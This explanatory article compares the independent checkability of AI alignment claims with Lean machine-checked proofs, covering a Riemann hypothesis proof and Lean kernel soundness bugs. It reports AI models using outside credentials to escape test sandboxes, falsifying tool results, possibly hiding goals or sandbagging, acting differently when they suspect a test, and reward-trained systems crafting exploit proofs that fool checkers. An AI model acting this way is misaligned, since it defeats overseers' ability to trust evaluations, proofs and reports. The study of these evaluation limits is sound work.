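# Independent checkability of alignment claims compared with machine-checked proofs

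## Checking a claim without trusting the person who makes it

Independent checkability is the degree to which an outsider can establish a claim from published material without relying on its author. It is unusually strong in mathematics, where an author can write a proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. A rival who thinks the author careless or dishonest can rerun the check and get the same verdict. Companies that build AI systems also make claims, such as that a system is safe to use, to people who have no particular reason to believe them. They support these claims with test scores, studies of what happens inside the system, and argument. A skeptic can usually check only part of this support, and how much depends on the kind of evidence.

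The systems in question are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by arithmetic. The input becomes a list of numbers, many layers of multiplication and addition transform that list, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers that the network multiplies by are its weights. For instance, a single unit with weights 2 and −1 doubles its first input, subtracts its second, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A large language model has billions of weights or more. An automatic training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them by repeatedly adjusting them in whichever direction makes the outputs score better. The resulting file of weights determines what the network computes but contains no description of the computation. Someone with a copy can run the network on any input and still not know why it gives the answers it does.

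An alignment claim is a statement that an AI system has, or lacks, a property that bears on whether it does what people intend. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, has no "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that could lead it, consistently and across a wide range of ordinary uses, to commit potentially catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic also made a much smaller claim about the same model, that on difficult tasks it sometimes falsifies the results of software tools that have failed. These two alignment claims need very different evidence.

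Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behavior by the computations inside it. Researchers may look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that produces a particular behavior, or build a detector that identifies some state from the network's intermediate numbers. These methods are attractive because they might reveal what a model's answers conceal. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of behavioral tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher.

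A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them numerically. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything else). Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. A score like this measures behavior directly and lets people compare models under the same conditions, but it covers only the scenarios in the test.

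### Certificates

Someone looking for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8051 can try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and will find a factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt. The lecture notes *Quadratic Sieve* show a quicker way for anyone who spots that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The person who receives the answer does not need to know either method. They can check it with one multiplication, 83 × 97, even if it came from a guess or from a known liar.

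An artifact is whatever someone hands over as evidence for others to examine. A certificate is an artifact that a simple procedure can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate for the claim that 8051 is not prime, because anyone can multiply them and get 8051.

Finding a certificate can take far longer than checking it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a lecture on the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. In E. T. Bell's account, which *Hunting Prime Numbers* quotes, Cole silently worked out the number on the board, multiplied two factors to get the same result, and sat down to applause. He reportedly told Bell later that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Historians tend to distrust Bell's stories, but anyone can check the factors by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287.

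Computer scientists have made this a design principle. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input x and return an answer y together with a witness w, also called a certificate. A separate checker accepts x, y and w only if w proves that y is the right answer for x. The checker must be simple, and the user must be able to see why w proves the answer correct. When both conditions hold, the program that found the answer can be complicated or full of bugs. Mehlhorn noted in a set of lecture slides that the program can even be kept secret, with only the checker published. This would suit AI companies that guard their weights, but they have no equivalent of w.

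A claim may be true even if its certificate is rejected, because the fault may lie only in the certificate. A good certificate also doesn't have to explain anything. For example, 83 × 97 doesn't show how anyone found the factors. *Is truth futureproof?* (Martens, Tosch and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes between machine-checked proofs written to convince and those written to explain. The software's confirmation matters more than the text when the aim is to convince, but a human has to be able to follow a proof that is meant to explain. Interpretability research leans heavily toward explaining, and it can leave a reader with a clear picture of how a network works but no way to tell whether that picture is true.

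### One case and every case

"This model lied here" is an existential claim, meaning it asserts that at least one case exists, so one transcript can establish it. The transcript has to be genuine, and lying requires more than a false statement, since the model must in some sense have had the truth available. "The model reported a tool result that the tool never returned" is easier to check because a log of the session is enough to show it.

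"This model has no hidden goal" is a claim about every situation the model could meet, so no number of good transcripts can establish it. Likewise, as McConnell and colleagues put it, software testing does not show the absence of bugs, because nobody can run a program on every input.

Suppose testers run a model on 1,800 scenarios, drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use, and see no failures. A model that fails in one situation out of 600 would still pass all of them about one time in twenty, because (1 − 1/600)¹⁸⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At a million conversations a day, that model would fail more than 1,600 times daily. Real tests provide weaker evidence than this, because their scenarios are not a random sample of real use, and because a model that can tell tests from real use might behave well only in tests, which is the main concern with hidden goals.

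Some universal claims have short certificates. McConnell and colleagues use the example of a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The question is whether one can color every point red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one. A coloring that works proves that the answer is yes. A no answer is a universal claim, because it means that every possible coloring fails, and with 50 points there are about a thousand trillion colorings. The certificate for this claim is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colors would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd, so finding one such loop in the graph rules out every coloring.

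This works because a small piece of mathematics links something visible (the loop) to all the cases nobody has examined. Model checking, a technique for deciding whether a program satisfies a formal property, faces the same asymmetry. When a check fails, most model checkers produce a run of the program that breaks the property, which anyone can replay. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) calls this a "certificate of badness" and notes that a successful check ordinarily yields nothing comparable. Its remedy is to generate, with some extra effort, a proof that a simpler, independent program can check, called a "certificate of goodness". That is possible because both the program and the property have exact mathematical descriptions, but nobody has such a description of the property "no hidden goal".

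Most reassuring alignment claims are universal, and developers argue for them by means other than proof. Anthropic's case about Opus 4.6 had three parts: its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, its assessment found no evidence of any, and the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from such an assessment. The case depends heavily on the third claim, because finding no evidence means little unless the assessment would have detected dangerous goals if they existed. This is a reasonable way to argue, and doctors do the same when they rule out a disease, but a skeptic who doubts one part needs evidence for that part, and much of the evidence is held inside the company. Anthropic wrote that none of the three claims was sufficient on its own and that it knew of no way to fully rule out new misbehavior in untested scenarios.

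Later documents are similarly hedged. A heading in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which is a probability judgment about a universal claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. That describes the result of a search and could be true of a model that sandbags. Anthropic had meanwhile raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so a few incidents had lowered its confidence in a universal claim.

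### Five questions for any artifact

Proofs, benchmark scores and interpretability results are so unlike one another that comparing them takes a common set of questions.

1. Is the claim stated exactly? "8051 is not prime" has one meaning. "Has no hidden goal" does not, because researchers have no agreed definition of a goal in terms of weights or outputs, and "dangerous" and "coherent" still leave a good deal to judgment. It helps to ask which result would refute the claim. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asked this about Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its higher cybersecurity risk tier: what results would have changed the company's mind? He did not know how to find the right answer.

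2. If the check passes, does the claim follow? With the factors of 8051 it does. With a benchmark, what follows is that the model behaved a certain way on those tasks, and the step to other situations is a further argument. Interpretability has a gap of its own. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between detecting hazards in a model's internal representations and the model's actual output. Evidence that a model represents a danger internally was poor evidence that it would act on it.

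3. Can an outsider run the check with what is published? Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. The nonprofit METR, which assessed that model's ability to do AI research, relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on background about earlier models, and it also used a source that it could not disclose. Publication does not guarantee success either. Martens and colleagues found that several machine-checked proofs from five to ten years ago no longer run without repairs, because the surrounding software has changed.

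4. Does it hold when the author tries to cheat? Nobody can fake a factorization. A developer could train a model on the test questions, or publish only the runs that went well. Anthropic acknowledged that training on its assessment data would probably make the results unreliable and said it knew of no instance, which outsiders have to take on its word. With AI there is also a second possible cheat, the model. Help Net Security reports that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict.

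5. Do different checkers reach the same verdict? Two people who multiply 83 by 97 will agree, or one of them will find a slip. Two judges who score a transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of test awareness may simply differ. Even the published result can leave readers unsure: cheema studied the system card closely and still found it unclear how common such awareness was.

These questions are a working test, not an established standard. Konrad and colleagues instead list six properties that an AI deployment should have before anyone authorizes it. One is independent checkability, because self-reported evidence may be incomplete or affected by a conflict of interest. They do not think authorization should wait for an explanation of the model's internals. Societies license surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, and rely on examinations, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw the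 license. This seems right as an objection to demanding certificates for every use of AI. It is less persuasive for hidden goals, because a system hiding a goal would also try to do well under examination.

### Checking, reproducing and replicating

Checking a certificate differs from reproducing or replicating a result, two ways scientists have long confirmed one another's work. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes that different fields use the two terms in contradictory ways. It defines reproducing a result as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicating it as getting consistent results from new data on the same question. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 to check a factorization neither repeats the search for the factors nor collects new data.

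The sandbox figure for Mythos 5.2 is much harder to check independently than a machine-checked proof. To reproduce the 3.1%, an outsider would need Anthropic's scenarios, its weakened sandbox, its scoring code and access to the model. Reproducing it would show only that Anthropic had counted correctly. If the scenarios were unrealistic or the scoring missed some kinds of escape, the reproduced figure would have the same flaw.

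To replicate the finding, the outsider would write new scenarios and run the model on them. This tests the claim itself, so it is the more informative check, but the result can be hard to interpret. If the new rate is 10%, the new scenarios may be harder, the old ones may have been too easy, or somebody may have made a mistake, and two honest teams could argue for months about which explanation is right. The National Academies caution that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean anything is wrong, and that finding the reason takes time and money.

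To check, in the strict sense, the claim that the model rarely leaves its sandbox, an outsider would need an artifact from which a simple procedure could prove it. No one has produced such an artifact. The log of a single escape would prove only that the model can get out, not how often it does.

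## Why a machine-checked proof convinces skeptics

A proof assistant lets an author present a mathematical argument as a certificate. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language whose symbols each have one exact meaning. A small part of the software, the kernel, then checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent cases, in 2013. In Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), he guesses that mathematicians like it mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met.

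### From statement to verdict

A very small theorem shows the whole process. If p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves it like this:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement. `Prop` means that p and q are propositions, `∧` means "and", and `→` means "implies". Everything after `by` is a script, a list of instructions for building a proof. `intro h` assumes p ∧ q and names its proof h. `apply And.intro` splits the goal into q and p, because proving each of them proves "q and p". The last two lines take q from the right half of h and p from the left half.

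The script itself never reaches the kernel. Lean runs it and produces a fully explicit proof object, which in this case amounts to one line:

```
fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is a function that turns any proof of p ∧ q into a proof of q ∧ p. The kernel checks it from the inside out. Since h proves p ∧ q, `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p. `And.intro` combines two proofs in the order given, so the result proves q ∧ p, and the whole function proves p ∧ q → q ∧ p. That matches the theorem stated in the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the function had used `And.intro h.left h.right` instead, it would have proved p ∧ q → p ∧ q, which is true but is not the stated theorem, and the kernel would have rejected it.

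The author could also have replaced the four instructions with the single word `grind`, which starts an automatic search. The kernel checks only the proof object, so whether it accepts the proof does not depend on how the author found it.

### Is it a proof, and of what?

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) asks why anyone should believe a person who hands over some computer files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. He divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system, meaning that every step follows by one of its rules, which a machine can check. The second is whether the formula at the end means what the person says it means. No machine can answer this question, because it requires comparing the formula with an informal idea that mathematicians share.

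Pollack recommends checking whether the files contain a derivation by running them through a simple checking program that the skeptic has read and understood. The skeptic then needs to understand a short program instead of a long proof. This helps only if the program is shorter than the proof. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe everything checked by NQTHM, an early proof assistant, would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer.

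A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proof objects that small independent programs can recheck, as Lean does. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began Automath, one of the first proof-checking projects, in the late 1960s. LCF, a 1970s system whose design Isabelle inherited, instead guards against errors by making "theorem" a special type of data that only a few trusted functions can create. One of them, for example, takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Even if the rest of the program is full of mistakes, it cannot create a theorem any other way. However, such a program can discard each step after using it, leaving no proof object. An outsider then has to rerun the author's script in the same software, unless someone has arranged to record the steps.

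To understand what has been proved, a skeptic only has to read the final statement, every definition it directly or indirectly depends on, and any assumptions. The skeptic can skip the thousands of intermediate results because the checker has already verified them.

### When the author may be cheating

A Lean project contains code that runs on the checker's computer, which gives a dishonest author ways to cheat. Crudely, the author can leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, or declare the desired result as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. One command exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, normally at most three standard ones. Subtler code can change how Lean interprets a statement, so that the screen shows one theorem while the kernel checks another. In a December discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Violeta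 Hernández recalled a proposal for a blockchain of verified Lean proofs, which other users had immediately found many ways to cheat.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. A later version of the manual lists "unaligned AI" and proof competitions with large rewards among the cases that call for the strictest check.

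That check uses a tool called comparator. The skeptic writes the theorem statement in a separate file, called the challenge, on a trusted machine. Comparator builds the author's project inside a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. It then replays the data through the kernel outside the sandbox, where the author's code can't interfere, and tests whether the proved theorem is identical to the one in the challenge file.

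The skeptic doesn't have to trust the author's honesty, but still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel, comparator and sandbox work, and that the challenge file correctly states what is to be proved. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, users can add a second kernel, nanoda, and then only one of the two has to be correct.

### The Riemann hypothesis

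The most demanding test came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

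On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The proof was a Lean project of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

People had little reason to take the claim on trust. Anthropic was about to make its stock market debut. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the note in which Alpöge admitted to publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he later wrote, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". He also said that the widely reported figure of 250,000 pages for a readable version was a joke.

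The next day the communities around Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the declaration, and IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints it in full. The declaration follows four criteria that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the announcement, so nobody chose them to suit the result.

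Buzzard asked whether the statement was the right one. Alpöge had not written the statement he proved. It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes, which would have been hard to do if the basic definitions were wrong.

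He asked whether the code compiled. Dozens of people reported that it did and that they had obtained the same exported proof file, so everyone was judging the same object. He also asked whether the code proved exactly the intended statement. The communities wrote a new file containing only Mathlib's statement and used comparator and a second tool to compare it with Alpöge's theorem.

Finally, Buzzard asked whether the proof exploited some flaw in Lean. Several checkers accepted the exported file, including Lean's official kernel and others that third parties wrote in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes standard set theory, as does nearly all of modern mathematics.

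Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and published a log. Head Topics reports that in his runs, nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over 3. He confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He also checked whether the result could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, which would probably fail if the statement proved were subtly too weak. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of his checks, including a repeat run of the whole export through Lean's official kernel, were still going on November 22.

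Alpöge had to trust the kernel, since he had not mastered the whole argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities did not have to trust him, Claude or Anthropic, but they did rely on their own software and their own definition. Outsiders wrote some of the checkers and ran them on their own machines, which answers a skeptic who objects that the Lean FRO has an interest in Lean looking reliable. Everyone else, including a number theorist who does not use Lean, has to trust those people or learn to run the tools. Trusting them still means trusting people, but they are strangers with different employers, and they would all have to be wrong in the same way.

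Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Claude and Lean's checker have little in common. Claude is statistical, while the checker applies fixed rules literally. This is a reply to skeptics who may feel that one computer program vouching for another proves little. Kernels, the core programs that check proofs, have had bugs, but two kernels written by different authors are unlikely to have the same bug.

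Skeptics can now choose from many proof checkers, or kernels. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares 36 of them, including one written in COBOL and one in assembly language, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine of the 36 wrongly accept at least one invalid proof, so a verdict from an arbitrary checker is weak evidence. The official kernel, nanoda and con-leche accept none of the invalid proofs.

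The people equipped to check the Riemann proof therefore generally accepted it within about a day of an interested party announcing it.

### What referees can and cannot do

Mathematicians usually check a proof by asking experts to read it. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. Their proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that a panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% certain it was correct. They could not certify the proof as a whole, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, and this led Hales to look for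 a way to check it by computer.

Hales announced that project in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014, so removing the last 1% of doubt took more than eleven years. Others can test the resulting formal proof for themselves, whereas they could only accept or reject the judgment of twelve referees who were 99% certain. The author has to do more work, though. Alpöge's proof took a day to check only because he and Claude had already written it out in Lean.

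Authors sometimes want this assurance themselves. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, was not fully sure of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. In 2020 he challenged the Lean community to check it by machine, and they succeeded.

Experts can also accept a proof that has a gap in it. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and mathematicians have relied on it for decades. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages, which very few people have tried to read in full. In the early 1980s leading experts declared it complete, although the part on one family, the quasithin groups, rested on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. The theorem was correct, but the experts had not had the full proof they thought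 they had. Readers can judge well whether a large argument makes sense as a whole, but they are much less reliable at confirming that every step is in place.

### Is a proof a social process?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that machine-checked proofs would never convince anyone the way mathematics does. In their view, people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, discuss it and look for holes. They thought people would not do this for formal proofs, so one "either believes them blindly as a pure act of faith, or not at all". Pollack, who quotes this passage, agrees that belief depends on social mechanisms but argues that these can work for formal proofs too, because independent checking lets a community examine them.

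The Riemann case supports Pollack, since belief grew by degrees. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" on the day of the announcement. He warned that one must make sure a Lean proof is "proving the thing that you want it to be proving", which is Pollack's question about meaning. His comments were followed by reports from people who had compiled the code, the comparison of statements, and results from one checker after another. Sutherland eventually put the chance that something was wrong at about zero.

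This was a social process, but it focused on the statement and the tools. Few people discussed the argument itself, because few were able to. Much of the work was done before the proof existed. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition, and in the December 2025 discussion Lean users wanted comparator to be "battle-tested so it is ready when it is actually needed". This kind of work can be reused for other theorems, whereas referees have to start over with each paper.

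De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right, however, that no proof convinces anyone by itself. A community that had not built and argued over these tools would have had no good reason to believe Alpöge's files. Some institutions also still want the older process. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. The institute will pay its million-dollar prize only after a solution has been published, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

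### Knowing that and knowing why

The most common complaint about the Riemann proof is about understanding, not correctness. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, said "We've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the approach to strip-mining. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarizes interviews recorded before the announcement, in which Jordan Ellenberg said that, for him, an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read would not count as a proof of the hypothesis.

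These objections are serious, but they don't bear on whether the theorem is true. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, describes proofs as providing understanding as well as the highest degree of certainty. A proof that experts can read usually provides both, so mathematicians seldom had to separate them. Commentators still conflate the two. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* suggests that the Riemann proof is so long that it will be a while before mathematicians can be satisfied it is correct. The proof's length makes it harder to understand, but nanoda still checked it in half an hour.

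The four color theorem shows that mathematicians can go a long time knowing that a result is true without understanding why. It states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it by having a computer check a huge number of cases. They accept the result, but Tao notes that there is still no conceptually clear proof.

People can also understand a proof without being certain that it is correct. After four years, Hales's referees must have understood a great deal about his argument, but they still could not certify it. In the same set of interviews, Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich says he does mathematics in order to understand. He adds that human intuition goes wrong, so mathematicians need rigorous proofs to test what they think they understand. Pollack writes that explanation "has no bearing on the correctness of a putative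 proof", though it helps people find proofs and see what a formal statement means.

Parties who distrust each other need certainty to settle a dispute, because a skeptic can dismiss an explanation as a plausible story and the author can reply only with more explanation. To reject Alpöge's theorem, a skeptic has to say which checker is broken or which definition is wrong, and others can then verify that objection.

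A checked proof may also make it easier to understand later why a theorem holds. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguishes a proof that is badly explained from one so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. He expects many people to work on the badly explained kind, with help from AI. Early signs suggest that at least some AI proofs are of this kind. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes a 49-page OpenAI paper on a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had reduced the argument to half a page. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft explanation of Alpöge's proof. If he has misread a step, his draft will mislead readers about why the theorem holds, but it will give them no new reason to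 doubt that it does.

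## What a checked proof leaves unproved

A machine-checked theorem can still go wrong in three ways. The checker may have accepted a proof it should have rejected. The theorem may not mean what its readers think. If the theorem is about a program or a device, it may rest on a wrong description of that program or device. The checker, the statement and the description all belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to establish the intended claim.

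### The false Collatz proof

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, made with AI assistance, that appeared to refute the conjecture but actually exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The proof had no gaps and depended on no axioms, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the bug "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses Candle, a rival checker that he co-wrote and that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

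On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan removed everything related to Collatz and was left with a short proof of False, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof. The file was itself a certificate that Lean's kernel had a bug. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can get a checker to accept a proof of False can get it to accept a proof of any statement. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) demonstrated this with a version that proves 0 = 1.

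The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The false proof had passed both checkers because Lean's kernel skipped a check that nanoda performed, and nanoda skipped a different one. It was designed to exploit both gaps by putting an expression that nanoda would accept in the place that Lean never examined. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so the false proof passed only an out-of-date copy of it. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

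*Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that the bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors. Running comparator with Lean's kernel alone would not have caught the false proof, but updating nanoda would have been enough to catch it.

### More checkers and more attacks

Lean and other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false theorem. Early in 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude to find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant. De Moura discussed the subject that March in a post, *Who Watches the Provers?*. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the Lean checker lean4lean, recalls that periodic news of soundness bugs in Rocq influenced Lean's design. Lean's developers wanted a simpler kernel, and they advertised its simplicity and the existence of several external checkers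 as reasons to expect fewer problems.

AI has made these bugs much easier to find. Three days before Kumar's project appeared, Lean's developers had fixed a different soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records. After the Collatz episode Daniel Selsam of OpenAI turned a cybersecurity model on the kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. He then reported three further ways to prove False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) gives the results for nanoda:

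| Fault in Lean's official kernel or the software under it | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
| --- | --- |
| Missing check behind the Collatz proof | Yes, in an old version, through a separate bug |
| Stored comparisons that made an answer depend on earlier questions | No |
| Wrong test for whether an expression is a proposition | Yes |
| Memory counter that overflowed on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | No |

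Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts the usual reply to such bugs, which is that more checkers, written by different people and attacked in public, will make a successful false proof rare. Paulson created Isabelle, which doesn't need to store proof objects. He wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. He also thinks storing them contributes to kernel errors, because the systems that do so seem to put more machinery in the kernel.

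De Moura's March post had already cited one counterexample, from 2022. The August results are a better answer, since nanoda rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted. But they also show that separate authorship does not make two programs fail independently. Both kernels failed because of the faulty test for propositions. Lean4lean had the same bug that Kumar exploited, because Carneiro had modeled that part on the official kernel. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this pattern in an experiment they published in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification, ran them on a million test cases, and found that several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance.

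How rare the failures are depends on who writes the proofs. Selsam's three exploits needed deliberately constructed input, which a mathematician making an honest mistake would be very unlikely to produce. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof has a reason to look for such input. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two users of these tools, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator, get the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and still take 48 hours or more to expose as flawed.

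Max is betting that it will happen, because training by reward consistently produces models that cheat. Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks the Lean community would notice quickly. A trick that gets a malformed definition past the kernel tends to fail when someone looks at the definition in another way. For instance, the definition in Kumar's project produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written as ordinary Lean code. Thomas worries more about size, because a small trick is easy to find in a small file, but language models can write 100 million lines.

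An author can also make the trusted base larger. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer without having the kernel redo the calculation. This saves time, but it makes the proof depend on the compiler and on the ordinary library code that the calculation uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a bug in a function that splits strings, not in the kernel. The security company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. A skeptic who lists the axioms behind such a proof will see an extra one for the compiled calculation, and can refuse to accept it.

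Another defense is a pair of kernels with correctness proofs, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a developer at the Lean FRO. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but it doesn't cover Lean's compiler or the runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now probably be accepted only if two unrelated compilers had matching faults.

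This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel would matter only if that proof exploited it, but an AI wrote the proof, so the possibility isn't absurd. The proof also relies on set theory, and no one can remove that reliance without assuming something else, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

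These failures have been easier to repair than to prevent. The false Collatz proof lasted three days, and its exploit is now a permanent test in the Kernel Arena, where anyone writing a new checker can run it. When a kernel turns out to have a bug, people can run old proofs through the corrected version instead of rereading them. De Moura warns that the current method won't work for the very largest projects, and one repository already exceeds 50 million lines. But a skeptic who runs several up-to-date checkers on a proof of ordinary size has little reason to worry about the checkers and more reason to worry about the statement being proved.

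### When the theorem says something else

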